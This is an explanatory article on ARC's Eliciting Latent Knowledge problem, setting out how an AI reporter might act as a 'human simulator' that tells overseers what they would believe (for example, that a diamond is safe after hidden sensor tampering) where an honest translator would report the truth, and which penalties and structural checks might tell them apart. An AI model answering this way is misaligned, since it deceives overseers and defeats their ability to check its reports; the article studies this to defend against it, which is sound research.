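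Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the same problem earlier, put more weight on errors in the data. Christiano and colleagues set them aside, because the simulator can win even without them. They also expected that any method that favoured the translator on perfect data would tolerate a few errors, as the inequality above suggests. They listed several ways to keep errors rare:

- An AI critic could point out how a person might be wrong, so that people withhold judgment in doubtful cases. ARC thought that an error rate of one in a billion might be achievable for the labels that remain.
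- A reporter that learns from only 10,000 examples can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. But the hardest predictors to translate may need far more data, and some ways of learning faster may favour the simulator.
- If a few examples decide which reporter training selects, the overseer may be able to find them by measuring their influence, then check or discard them.

In practice, networks do not copy every error. A strong model trained only on a weaker model's labels can become more accurate than its teacher, though *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that it still does worse than a model trained on true labels. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) shows mathematically that what a student inherits depends on the shape of the teacher's errors, because the student filters some of them out. This offers some reassurance about haphazard mistakes, but less about people being fooled by a convincing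 picture, since that mistake follows a simple rule that a capable reporter could easily learn. Harris and colleagues similarly argue that flattery persists because a simple habit of agreeing earns a lot of reward.

### If the predictor already models people

People appear in the videos, so a good predictor probably has a model of how they behave. In *a naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, written before the ELK report, Christiano worried that a system could reuse this model to say what people would say, while honest answers might require new machinery to translate its knowledge into words. A reader's summary of the post mentions a follow-up idea of keeping the system from learning about people at all, but this seemed hard in practice.

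By the time of the report, Christiano and his co-authors considered it a secondary problem that the reporter might reuse the predictor's model of people. Preventing this would not stop the reporter from learning its own model, which might still be simpler than translating a very unfamiliar predictor. A remedy for this harder case would probably deal with reuse too. Their counterexamples therefore have the reporter model people by itself, which also covers predictors that know nothing about people. Reuse leaves the reporter less to learn and so perhaps makes a simulator more likely, but the argument works without it.

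### The hope that training finds the translator

Gradient descent may be more likely to produce one reporter than another, even if both have the same loss. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the AI chooses between telling the truth and saying what the questioner believes, either for inscrutable reasons or by flipping a coin. But Harris and colleagues cite evidence that networks fit simpler functions earlier in training. If translating is the simpler way to answer, training may produce a reporter that translates without any special method.

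Christiano and colleagues thought this plausible at first sight. The predictor has to understand the scene anyway, so the most natural way to answer may be to put that understanding into words. After seven years of talking with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of the optimists expected to find some way to make sufficiently capable models report their beliefs honestly. But many alignment researchers doubted the whole project. Christiano disagreed with them mainly about method, because he wanted to find the simplest hard case before concluding that the problem was hard.

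ARC replies to the optimists that the method has to work for every plausible predictor. If the predictor uses concepts close to human ones, translation may well be the simplest way to answer. If it uses very different concepts, translation could be long and complicated, while simulating a person would be no harder. The optimists may still be right about the networks that people actually train. To guarantee the result, though, the overseer would need a way to make training produce the translator even when translation is complicated, such as a penalty on the simulator's computation or structure.

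## When the model's concepts do not match ours

An overseer who can see every activation might look for the unit that represents the diamond, by checking units one at a time or by training a reporter that can read only a few of them. But the overseer might pick the wrong unit, for example one that is active whenever a person watching the video would believe the diamond is there. Christiano and colleagues thought that the unit's connections to other units might reveal the mistake.

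But the predictor may have no unit for the diamond. If it tracks atoms, none of the variables describing the roughly 10²² atoms in a one-carat diamond means "diamond". The reporter then needs a rule for which arrangements of atoms count as a diamond. That rule is fairly short because the carbon atoms form a simple repeating lattice, but a rule that picks out a person or a working camera would be far longer. The worst cases for ARC are those in which the rule is more complex than the predictor. A reporter that complex could easily construct the concept on its own instead of finding it in the predictor.

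An ontology is the set of things that a model of the world has variables for. ARC uses "ontology identification" for the special case of ELK in which the predictor does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human's, and the main difficulty is working out how.

Christiano and colleagues did not think a mismatch about basic physics, as in the atoms example, was very likely, and they expected the right translation to be relatively easy to pick out if one did occur. A predictor might instead use concepts more abstract than ours. For example, it might forecast what a society will do from unfamiliar principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person believes. It could still forecast what individuals will say, which is all a human simulator would need, but a translator would have to reconstruct each person's beliefs from those principles.

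Christiano and colleagues worried most about messy mismatches, in which the predictor's variables are neither more nor less detailed than human concepts and people have no words for them. The predictor might mix beliefs about the world with habits of reasoning, or rely on a web of correlations with no hierarchy. They pointed to the language models of 2021, in which researchers could recognise some structures but not many others. They thought these models might still use mostly human concepts, but that models might become harder to understand as they surpassed people.

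### The Game of Life in full

Messy mismatches are hard to write down, so ARC worked out a simple one in detail, using the Game of Life from the previous section. Each cell on the grid has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of them are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Every other cell is dead at the next step. In a row of three live cells, the middle one has two live neighbours and survives, while the two at the ends have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come to life. The row turns into a column, and at the next step it turns back.

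The predictor knows these rules and assigns a probability to every possible history of the grid. When it receives an observation, it discards the histories that don't fit and rescales the rest. People, who see only the counts for large blocks, reason in the same way about histories of objects. Their model of the world contains seven kinds of object:

| Object | Live cells | Behaviour | Origin, as people understand it |
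|---|---|---|---|
| Active | Varies | Grows and shrinks at random | Two objects collide |
| Stable | Varies | Stays still | Active turns into it on 10% of steps |
| A | 4 | Stays still | Active decays into it on 5% of steps |
| B | 3 | Moves back and forth | Active decays into it on 3% of steps |
| C | 6 to 8 | Flickers between sizes | Active decays into it on 1% of steps |
| D | 5 | Moves diagonally | Active emits one on 2% of steps |
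| E | 13 | Moves along a row or column, twice as fast as D | Active emits one on 0.1% of steps |

"Active" and "Stable" are labels for whatever people can't identify. The percentages also reflect what people can't see, because the rules for the cells are not random.

Slightly simplified, the two reporters from the previous section look like this in pseudocode, for any object:

```
def translator(cell_histories, object, place, time):
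    pattern = cell_pattern_of(object)
    answer = 0
    for history, p in cell_histories:
        if pattern is at place in history[time]:
            answer += p
    return answer

def simulator(cell_histories, object, place, time):
    answer = 0
    for history, p in cell_histories:
        counts = live_cells_per_block(history)
        for story, belief in human_inference(counts):
            if object is at place in story[time]:
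                answer += p * belief
    return answer
```

The translator and the simulator can disagree. Suppose a collision has left five live cells in a block. They might form a D, which players call a glider, or a motionless shape called a boat. The predictor uses the earlier counts and the exact rules to give the boat a probability of 0.9 and the D 0.1. The forecast ends before a D could leave the block, so the counts are the same in both cases. Suppose people who saw those counts would give the D a probability of 0.6. The translator answers 0.1, and the simulator answers 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.6.

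The reporters also differ in how much information they must contain. The translator needs `cell_pattern_of`, a dictionary that lists the cells of every object, while the simulator needs `human_inference`, which is mostly the table above.

Now let the objects grow, and let n be the number of cells in the box that encloses one. Writing out the pattern as ones and zeros takes n bits. If the larger object behaves as before, its row in the human's table changes only in the number of live cells, which takes about log₂ n bits to write. Suppose that the rest of the human's model takes 10,000 bits. The lengths are then roughly

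translator: n

simulator: 10,000 + log₂ n

| Cells in the box | Translator | Simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (enough for a D) | 9 bits | 10,004 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 10,010 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 bits | 10,020 bits |

The 10,000 bits and the logarithm are only illustrations. Christiano and colleagues claim that the translator's length grows in proportion to n while the simulator's grows more slowly, so the translator may eventually be longer. Under a similar assumption about how coarsely people observe large objects, the translator may also become slower. The obvious remedy, penalising long or slow reporters, could therefore favour the simulator.

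The argument works only if the patterns have no short description, because a large object that repeats a small motif would need far fewer than n bits. Large objects must also behave as simply as small ones, or the human's table would grow too. Neither assumption has to hold in practice, but ARC's breaker needs only one consistent case in which both do. The rules for the cells stay the same length however large the objects become, so if the predictor also needs only a short description of the grid's likely starting states, the translator may end up longer than the predictor.

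The Alignment Research Center later returned to the example with a different approach. *Finding gliders in the game of life* looks for the "reason" behind correlations in the model's output and uses it to locate the gliders.

### Miasma, chairs and strawberries

In the Game of Life, each object is a definite pattern of cells, so nobody can dispute what a correct translation would be. Some human concepts have no such definite counterpart. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who believe that flu comes from miasma, or bad air, and who ask questions of an AI that models flu as caused by viruses.

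Suppose that ten guests at a party fall ill, and that people's only explanation for such a cluster is miasma, or bad air. If the guests caught a virus through the air, ARC would want the AI to say that miasma was present, because "miasma" is people's name for whatever really causes these clusters. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say that it wasn't, because the cluster would only look like a case of miasma. But people who believe in miasma have never had to decide whether catching the virus from a door handle counts, and their concept doesn't determine the answer.

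ARC set aside cases like miasma because the idea is too vague to provide a clear counterexample. Deciding what the AI should say about it would be a problem for philosophy rather than machine learning.

A question can be clear even when the AI's concepts differ deeply from ours. Suppose the AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, with no variable for a lasting object, and someone asks whether this is the chair they were sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes if nobody has touched the chair. If somebody has swapped it for one chosen to look identical, the AI would clearly be wrong to say that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it.

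Asking about an object's history can help when it is unclear what the object is. If an AI assembles a strawberry from scratch, people may disagree about whether it is really a strawberry, and ARC does not require an answer. The owner can instead ask whether the strawberry came from a plant, whether that plant grew from the seed of another, and so on, back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. It is clear what that earliest plant was, and for a strawberry made from scratch, the answer to the first question is no.

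### Where the problem came from

The first account of the problem that ARC knew of, De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), was about goals rather than questions. It describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model of the world that does not refer to atoms, the goal no longer has a clear meaning.

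De Blanc's remedy was to translate the new model into the old one. For each state of the new model, a map φ gives the probabilities of the old states that might match it. If U is the value of each old state, the value of a new state is the average of U over those matches. A second map, ψ, goes the other way. A computer search adjusts both maps until each model can stand in for the other as well as possible:

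ψ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ  and  A₀ φ ≈ A₁

Here Tˣ describes how an action x changes the state, A describes what the agent's sensors show in each state, and the subscripts 0 and 1 mark the old and new models. The same conditions must also hold with the models exchanged.

De Blanc tested this on an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor. The agent's model of the corridor had four squares at first and was then replaced by one with five. The agent could detect only whether it was at the left end, the right end or neither. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one and split the new middle square about evenly between the two old inner squares, so the agent's goal was still to reach the right-hand end.

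De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. ARC raised a different objection, which applies to the vault. Suppose in one state a thief has taken the diamond and tampered with the sensors so that they show exactly what they would if the diamond were still there. The search gets its best score by matching this state with the one in which the diamond is safe, because the two look alike and continue to look alike. The resulting translation reports that the diamond is safe, as a human simulator would.

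*Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) described the problem as one of learning from labels. One person puts objects in front of an AI's webcam, and another presses a button when they see a strawberry. The AI is supposed to learn the concept "strawberry", but "whatever makes this person press the button" fits the labels at least as well.

An overseer could forbid the AI to use its model of the person. Yudkowsky warned that this might fail, because the AI could instead learn a very complicated property of the object on the pedestal that happens to contain a model of how the person would react. A person inspecting the network might then find a variable that seems to describe the strawberry but has the same value for a good plastic copy. Yudkowsky did not think this problem was impossible to solve. One suggestion was to let the AI learn the concept well and then stop it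 from becoming any more complex.

John Wentworth gave the problem another name in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He asked which functions of which variables, in the world or in another model, correspond to the variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. People care about things they will never observe, such as the happiness of strangers, so an AI that serves them has to know what the variables in their models refer to.

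Some concepts people care about refer to nothing real. A person may want ghosts to be happy, but no improvement in the AI's model will tell it how to help. "Tree", by contrast, refers to a pattern that occurs all over the Earth. Examining one tree teaches you about others, so even an alien with a very different model of the world could find the concept useful. ARC regarded the pointers problem as essentially the same as ontology identification. Earlier writers, though, often wanted a translation between the AI's concepts and ours that would still work in very strange futures, whereas ARC needed correct answers only to straightforward questions.

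### When a translation is guaranteed

The tree example suggests that the concepts people care about may be ones that any good predictor would have. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) cites evidence for this. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before they hear the word. Neural networks contain what appear to be representations of human concepts, and different networks seem to arrive at similar ones.

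Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know when such agreement is guaranteed. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who both predict a pair of observable variables, X₁ and X₂. Alice explains how the two are related with a latent variable Λᴬ, and Bob does so with Λᴮ. The theorem uses three conditions:

- **Agreement.** Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to X₁ and X₂.
- **Mediation.** Each agent's latent variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common, so that P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ).
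- **Redundancy.** Either observable alone is enough to determine Alice's variable, so that Λᴬ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂).

Under the theorem's assumptions of agreement and mediation, Λᴬ is guaranteed to be a function of Λᴮ, whatever latent variable Bob uses, if and only if Λᴬ also satisfies redundancy. A variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is called a natural latent.

If Alice's variable satisfies redundancy, X₁ and X₂ each determine it, so its value is information they share. Anything they share must pass through Bob's variable, so his variable must determine hers too. Conversely, the theorem allows Bob to use either X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent variable. If Alice's variable is a function of his in both cases, then X₁ and X₂ each determine it, and it satisfies redundancy.

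The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent. You get almost the same estimate of it from either of two well-separated portions, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing about one portion from the details of the other. The bias of a die is another example, with the first 500 rolls as X₁ and the next 500 as X₂. The theorem allows for small errors in mediation and redundancy.

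Here Alice is the vault's owner and Bob is the predictor. In ARC's game, nothing guarantees that the predictor meets its side of the conditions. Mediation is easy to satisfy if Λᴮ can be the whole latent state. In the Game of Life, for example, the full history of the cells determines every count. Agreement is harder to satisfy, because the predictor is useful precisely where it forecasts the video better than the owner can.

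Even a slight disagreement between two agents can give them very different natural latents. An earlier post, *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, describes a channel that carries a million-bit message from X₁ to X₂. One agent is almost certain that the output copies the input, and the other is almost certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. About 50 bits of evidence would move either agent to the other's view, yet the first agent's natural latent contains the whole message and the second's contains nothing. The post offers a partial fix that constructs the latents differently, but its guarantee weakens as the number of observables grows. Some readers replied that an AI's training data and a person's experience probably don't differ in this way.

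The redundancy condition on the owner's concept raises a further difficulty. If X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras, redundancy means that either picture alone reveals whether the diamond is there. If that were always true, a human simulator could also answer correctly from the pictures, and nobody would need a translator.

Approximate redundancy doesn't solve this. Suppose both cameras always show a diamond, but in one scene in 1,000 the diamond is a fake. A picture then leaves, on average, only about 0.011 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is real. The theorem guarantees that the predictor's variables leave at most about twice that, so a predictor with no information about the fakes would meet the guarantee. The owner could choose different observables, such as two parts of the stone itself, but would then have to agree with the predictor about things that neither camera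 shows.

When the theorem applies, it shows that a translation exists, but it doesn't limit the translation's length or provide a way to find it. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents would still have to work out which words refer to which natural latents, so the overseer would need a way to tell a right mapping from a wrong one. In the Game of Life, the simulator may still be the shorter reporter even though a translation exists for every object. The evidence that minds and networks tend to share concepts is a better reason for hope about the predictors people actually train. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered such optimism plausible but didn't think anyone knew enough to be confident.

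### Predictors that learn and plan

So far, we have assumed that all the predictor's knowledge is in a single model that stays fixed after training. But a predictor could learn while it runs. After identifying the objects in a scene, for example, it might train a small special-purpose model to simulate their interactions more quickly. That inner model would have its own variables, which could mean something different for every scene.

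A reporter could not store a translation for each of these inner models in advance. It would have to find one for each input, which means solving a small version of ELK every time. The easiest way might be to train an inner reporter to give the answers a person would give, which would create another human simulator inside the first network.

A predictor might also plan its calculations, using an inner model to choose which ones to do on an internal scratchpad. Those calculations could build further models containing their own knowledge. Other kinds of internal reasoning seem less troublesome. For example, ARC expected a translator could treat logical deduction much like inference in a Bayes net.

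Christiano and colleagues had only rough ideas for dealing with these "learned optimizers". Machine learning might help people locate the inner learner and apply ELK to it directly. They might also require the network to give evidence that a trustworthy procedure had produced each answer. A solution for the outer network might also work unchanged on the inner one, though this did not seem particularly likely for any method they had considered.

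ARC worked on ontology identification first because a solution for learned optimizers would probably have to build on it. Learned optimizers might be straightforward once ontology identification was solved, or they might contain most of the difficulty. Christiano and colleagues were "very uncertain" whether ontology identification made up 50% or 5% of what remained of ELK.

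## Choosing the honest reporter by its cost

When the translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, the overseer can still compare how they arrive at them. Full access to the network lets the overseer measure a reporter's size, its running time and which of the predictor's activations it reads, and charge for any of these during training:

total loss = answer loss + λ × penalty

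If the labels contain no errors, training favours whichever of the two reporters has the lower penalty, however small λ is. But λ must not be too large. On the training set of 700 safe scenes and 300 obvious thefts, a reporter that always answers "yes" has an average answer loss of 0.3 and a description length close to zero. If the penalty counts bits and the translator is 10 million bits long, any λ above 0.00000003 gives "always yes" a lower total loss than the translator.

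The hard part is to find a penalty that is lower for the translator than for the simulator in every plausible predictor.

### Complexity

The simulator has to contain a model of how people reason, including all the relationships between their concepts and a procedure for drawing conclusions from a video. The translator only needs to define each concept in terms of the predictor's variables. It can leave out how diamonds, thieves and cameras affect one another, because the predictor already models those interactions. One might therefore expect the translator to be simpler.

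The overseer exploits this by penalizing complexity. In their pseudocode, Christiano and colleagues use the sum of the reporter's squared weights as the penalty. Another option is early stopping, which ends training before the reporter has time to learn anything elaborate. They did not compare such measures in detail because they expected one counterexample to defeat essentially all of them.

The overseer could go further and train a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. The translator would then need only a few definitions, but the simulator would still need the entire human model, because a person may use almost anything they know to answer one question about a video. A reliable reporter for even one question would be useful, because the overseer could then train a general reporter and require it to agree with the narrow one.

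However, the simulator's size depends only on the human's model, while the translator's can grow with the predictor. Suppose someone asks how many people are in the room. If the predictor describes the room as a collection of rigid bodies, the definition of a person might be fairly short. It could get longer as the predictor moves to molecules, then atoms, then fields. Christiano and colleagues admit that this example is not very realistic, and that the growth cannot continue forever because the physical world has finite complexity. But other mismatches could have the same effect, and they thought existing networks already looked complex enough inside to make translation complex too.

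The next table uses invented numbers. The simulator takes 100 million bits regardless of the predictor. A translator for all questions is 0.1% of the predictor's size, and a translator for one question is a thousandth the size of the full translator.

| Predictor (bits) | Translator, all questions | Translator, one question | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1 million | 1,000 | 100 million |
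| 100 billion | 100 million | 100,000 | 100 million |
| 1 trillion | 1 billion | 1 million | 100 million |
| 1,000 trillion | 1 trillion | 1 billion | 100 million |

For the general reporter, the penalty favours the translator until the predictor reaches 100 billion bits, and the simulator after that. Limiting the reporter to a single question raises the crossover to 100 trillion bits, so narrower questions delay the failure but do not prevent it.

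### Running time

The simulator has to run inference through the human's model to answer even one question, whereas the translator can look up what the predictor has already inferred. This suggests penalizing a reporter for the time it takes. The overseer would calculate that time from the reporter's architecture and input rather than measure it with a clock, because gradient descent needs a quantity that changes smoothly with the weights.

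Making the predictor larger seems to defeat this penalty too. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer almost any question. If the simulator's running time didn't grow with the predictor, a large enough predictor would make the translator slower than the simulator.

But the simulator may need more time on harder scenes, where it must consider more possible explanations to match the labels. Working out what happened from a video can be very hard, but the translator can avoid this work because the predictor has already done something similar to make its forecast.

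Suppose that, for the camera with a hundred software flaws, the simulator needs a million steps to check for each flaw and the translator needs a billion steps to look up the answer. The simulator is faster with 100 flaws, which take it 100 million steps to check, but slower with 10,000, which take it 10 billion. A larger predictor may slow the translator down, but it may also detect subtler tampering, which gives the simulator more to search for. The translator's advantage could therefore last as predictors grow. Christiano and colleagues wrote that this case "offers much more hope" than their earlier counterexamples.

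The penalty still fails if the training questions require only easy inference. The simulator then takes roughly the same time regardless of the predictor's size, while the translator slows down as the predictor grows and eventually takes longer than the simulator.

Adding hard questions helps only if the predictor has worked out the answers. If a video shows an encrypted message and someone asks what it says, neither the simulator nor the predictor can work out the answer, so the translator has nothing to look up. The overseer needs scenes that are hard to interpret from the video but easy for a reporter that uses the predictor's conclusions, and people must be able to label them correctly. Translation also has to save more time than any other change to the simulator would. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone would construct such a dataset, and left the problem for further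 research.

*Musings on the Speed Prior*, a reply to the 2021 report, is more sceptical. It argues that if the overseer penalises computation time heavily enough, the best-scoring reporter is a lookup table of memorised training answers. The table is fast, but it can't answer a question about a new scene.

A weaker penalty can produce a less obvious version of the same failure. In the essay's example, a model learns to forecast the motion of spheres bouncing in a box, and in training most spheres collide only with their close neighbours. A penalty on length favours a general rule for any two spheres, but a penalty on time favours checking only the neighbours, which makes the forecasts go wrong once the spheres mix. More varied training data would reduce the problem.

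One reader objected that a lookup table takes time too. In a circuit of logic gates, the number of successive steps needed to select one of n stored answers grows with log n, and a very simple rule, such as checking whether a number is odd, can be faster. The reply was that realistic tasks are unlikely to have such fast solutions.

To avoid lookup tables, the overseer has to charge for length as well as time. The translator then has the lower total only if

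λ_time × (simulator's time − translator's time) > λ_length × (translator's length − simulator's length)

In ARC's worst case, the right-hand side grows without limit as the predictor gets larger. The time saved would have to grow at least as fast, so the counterexample to the complexity penalty returns. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* makes a similar point about penalties on circuit depth, the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Reusing the predictor's work may save steps, but without very careful adjustment the simulator could still be selected because it is shorter to describe.

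The overseer could instead count the gates in a circuit. This measures length and computation together, so there are no separate weights to adjust. *Musings on the Speed Prior* finds no strong reason to expect that this would or would not balance the two correctly for ELK.

### Reading the predictor early

The predictor produces its forecast of the video at the end of its computation. It must have computed what happens to the diamond before then, so a reporter that needs the forecast to locate the diamond looks suspicious.

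The overseer can therefore let the reporter choose which activations to read, and penalize it for all the computation needed to produce them. This is like attaching an answering head to every layer of the network and preferring the heads on earlier layers. The penalty must also include the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could read only the predictor's inputs and repeat all of the predictor's computation without penalty.

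Christiano and colleagues found a way to combine the two penalties into a single penalty on running time. The network uses random numbers, ε, to sample a latent state one variable at a time. The overseer can give the reporter ε, the video so far and the planned actions, but not the latent state. The reporter then has to recompute any latent variable it uses, and a later variable takes longer because the reporter must first compute the variables that lead to it.

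Suppose the forecast covers one minute, and the predictor computes it second by second. A thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera and takes the diamond at second 20. At second 50 the screen rips, and anyone watching can tell that something is wrong. The translator can answer that the diamond is gone once the computation reaches second 20. The simulator has to continue because a clue might appear later in the video. The penalty therefore favours the translator in this scene.

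The order can be reversed. Suppose a careful robber tampers with the camera at second 10, so that it will show a safe diamond whatever happens, and reaches the diamond at second 30. The video won't reveal the tampering, and the robber will go through with the theft only if nobody can detect it. At second 10, the predictor can already predict that a person watching will believe the diamond is safe, but it can't yet predict whether the robber will take it.

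A reporter under pressure to answer quickly stops as soon as it finds an argument that settles its answer. An honest reporter answers "yes" when it finds an argument that the diamond will be in the room. A dishonest reporter can do the same, but it can also answer "yes" when it finds an argument that a person will *believe* the diamond is in the room. In the robber's case, the dishonest reporter answers "yes" at second 10.

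This shortcut never increases the reporter's training loss, because the labels record what confident people believe. If it saves any time on the training scenes, training can select the reporter that uses it. The reporter can stop even earlier, as soon as it has computed that the person is unlikely to be confident that the diamond is gone, because the training set excludes questions the person is unsure about.

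The shortcut becomes more valuable as the predictor grows. When each further variable takes a lot of computation, even a small chance of stopping early justifies a long search for a reason to stop. The vault's own planner makes the problem worse, because if tampering before the theft is the only kind that makes the reporter output "yes", a search for highly rated plans will tend to find plans that include it.

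Several entries in the Alignment Research Center (ARC) prize contest penalized a reporter for how many activations it reads instead of how late they come in the model's computation. ARC answered the versions that let the reporter choose which activations to read with a counterexample of the same structure. Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than working out what is true.

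### Training a sequence of reporters

All the penalties so far apply to a reporter for a finished predictor. Derek Shiller, Beth Barnes and Nate Thomas, and Oam Patel each won prizes for proposals that apply the penalty while the predictor is still improving. The overseer trains a series of predictors M₁, M₂, …, M_N, each a little stronger than the last, with a reporter for each. The penalty is on the change from one reporter to the next:

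penalty for R_k₊₁ = complexity of the difference between R_k and R_k₊₁

For a simple enough first predictor, translation may be the simplest way to answer, so R₁ may well be a translator. After that, the reporter can become a simulator only by acquiring a model of how people reason. Acquiring that model takes at least some fixed amount of work, and updating the existing translator should always take less if the steps between predictors are small enough.

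With the invented numbers from the complexity table, the predictor grows from 1 billion bits to 1 trillion, and the translator grows from 1 million bits to 1 billion. An overseer who trained only the last reporter would get the simulator, which is ten times shorter than the final translator. If the overseer instead divides the growth into 1,000 equal steps, each step adds just under 1 million bits to the translator, while switching to the simulator would add about 100 million. Keeping the translator therefore takes fewer additional bits at every step.

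The proposal is a more precise version of a hope that ARC found common among machine-learning researchers. They expect a system that developers make honest early in training to stay honest, because staying honest takes only small updates while becoming dishonest would take a larger one.

ARC's counterexample is a predictor that acquires a second, fundamentally different way of forecasting. In the Game of Life, for instance, a predictor can track either cells or gliders, and there may be no obvious way of forecasting halfway between the two. The predictor can still change gradually, by averaging the forecasts from the two methods:

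forecast = (1 − w) × old method + w × new method

Although w can rise smoothly from zero during training, a complete translator needs a second set of definitions for the new method's variables as soon as w is above zero. Those definitions are just as long when w is 0.01 as when it is 0.9. If they take 500 million bits in the numerical example, the translator must grow in a single step by more than the 100 million bits needed for a simulator, however finely the overseer divides the training.

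The update with the lowest penalty is then to keep the translator for the old method and add a simulator for the new one. Whether the resulting reporter is honest depends on how the predictor happens to store the relevant knowledge. As the predictor relies more on the new method, more of the answers come from the simulator.

The predictor might learn to connect the two methods because doing so helps it predict. For example, it could simulate most of a Game of Life grid with gliders and convert an important region into cells when it needs more detail. The reporter could then use that conversion to extend its existing translation. ARC replied that the counterexample already assumes that translating into human terms is more complex than either forecasting method. We can then easily also assume that improving the new method would help the predictor more than learning to convert between the two,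 until the new method replaces the old one entirely.

### How complex can a translation be?

These counterexamples rely on translation becoming very hard to compute. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, pointed out that this is a problem for ELK as a whole, not only for the penalties, because ELK is intractable if the correct translation can be arbitrarily hard to compute. Demski concluded that either a solution must include an argument that translations cannot be too complex, or ARC must narrow the problem.

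Christiano replied that the translator can become arbitrarily complex in absolute terms, but that it isn't clear it can do so relative to the predictor. If the translator's complexity were always 0.1% of the predictor's, it would grow without limit as the predictor did, yet training both would take little more compute than training the predictor alone. Demski had understood the claim to be about relative complexity from the start, and asked why Christiano thought there might be a limit.

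Christiano's reason depends on what counts as knowledge. If the predictor knows only what it actually uses to lower its loss, then the translator has to extract only things that play a part in the predictor's computation. There is then "some hope" of a limit like this:

translator's complexity ≤ predictor's complexity + a term that depends only on the human's model

Christiano did not prove this. Whether it is plausible depends partly on how much reasoning the translator has to add. A predictor might track the positions of the diamond and the walls without working out whether the diamond is inside the vault. A person would know how to compare the two, so the term for the human's model could cover that step. It is less clear that the term could cover questions whose answers take a long chain of further calculations, and people could ask an unlimited number of such questions.

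Demski proposed to deal with this by treating knowledge as a matter of degree. A system has "L-knowledge" of a fact if some program can read a record of the system's computation and report the fact correctly, and the program's length K and running time T satisfy

K + log T < L

With logarithms to base 2, a program 20 units long that takes 1,024 steps has a total of 20 + 10 = 30. A low total means a small addition to the system would be enough to report the fact. ARC could then require honest answers only up to some value of L, rather than for everything that follows logically from what the predictor has computed. Demski warned that the right program could be intractable to find even if it was easy to run.

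It also matters whether "complexity" means length or computation time, and Christiano's reply was about computation time. In the Game of Life, the translator can be longer than the predictor. But checking the cells in a pattern takes no more computation than simulating them, so the translator could still be fast compared with the predictor.

Christiano's limit would help meet ARC's demand for competitiveness, but it would not make the penalties select the honest reporter. In the complexity table, a translator for a trillion-bit predictor is only 0.1% of the predictor's size, so the overseer could easily use it. But the simulator is ten times shorter than the translator, so a penalty on length would still select the simulator.

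### What ARC thought the penalties achieved

Christiano and colleagues believed that the penalties make it harder for a bad reporter to succeed and narrow the range of predictors for which training prefers it. They had at first thought the core problem was finding any loss function that favours the translator. By the end of 2021, they thought several of their techniques could deal with the simplest version of that problem. They no longer knew whether they faced a fundamental obstacle or only many technical problems with particular methods.

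They found the penalties on running time and late reading particularly promising, because these might force even a bad reporter to learn how to translate. The reporter in the robber's case has learned to do so. It looks for arguments about where the diamond is, as an honest reporter would, but goes wrong because it also accepts arguments about what people will believe. If the overseer knew about such a shortcut in advance, they could allow for it in training and remove it afterwards, leaving only the translator.

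In general, the overseer would not know which shortcuts to expect. Christiano and colleagues suggested finding them with imitative generalization. A person with AI help would take the reporter's place in training and try to answer the questions with the lowest total loss. Machine learning would be used to find any information that helped, including definitions of human concepts in the predictor's terms and shortcuts for answering faster. After training, the overseer would ask the same person to use this information to give true answers, whatever the penalty.

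This depends on penalties strong enough that a typical bad reporter uses translation internally, which they considered plausible but less than 50% likely. The person would also need the information in a usable form, and providing it might take more resources than training a reporter directly.

If Christiano and colleagues had been given a powerful AI with little time to prepare, they would have trained many reporters with different combinations of penalties and treated a plan as suspect if any one of them reported tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails on new scenes is most likely behaving like a human simulator, so when reporters disagree, the one that reports something a person would have missed deserves more trust. One honest reporter could then be enough to expose a bad plan, even if some penalties accidentally favoured the simulator. This reasoning fails if training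 rewards the reporters for raising alarms or for disagreeing with one another. Christiano and colleagues thought an approach like this might work in practice for ontology mismatches but would almost certainly fail for predictors large enough to contain learned optimizers.

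## Choosing the honest reporter by its structure

Penalties on size and running time fail when the translator is the larger or slower of the two reporters. But the reporters also read different parts of the predictor, and only the simulator contains a model of how people reason. An overseer who can read every weight might recognise these structural differences regardless of the reporters' size or speed.

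Many ideas of this kind came from a prize contest that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) held in early 2022. ARC reports that it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000 in 32 prizes and 24 honourable mentions. To win a prize, an entry had to survive every counterexample ARC had already published. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* combines those counterexamples into one imaginary world, in which the predictor is enormous but has a short description, translation is long and slow, simulation takes little compute, and some tampering leaves no trace that later action could reveal. ARC offered prizes of up to $50,000 but awarded none above $20,000, and it found a new counterexample to every family of winning entries.

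### A reporter that fits only one predictor

As the example of variables 38 and 187 showed, a translator made for one predictor gives nonsense on another. The simulator keeps working on any predictor that stores the video in the same place. Christiano and his co-authors therefore considered penalising a reporter for working with too many predictors, and called the property they wanted "specificity":

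penalty = log(number of predictors the reporter works well with)

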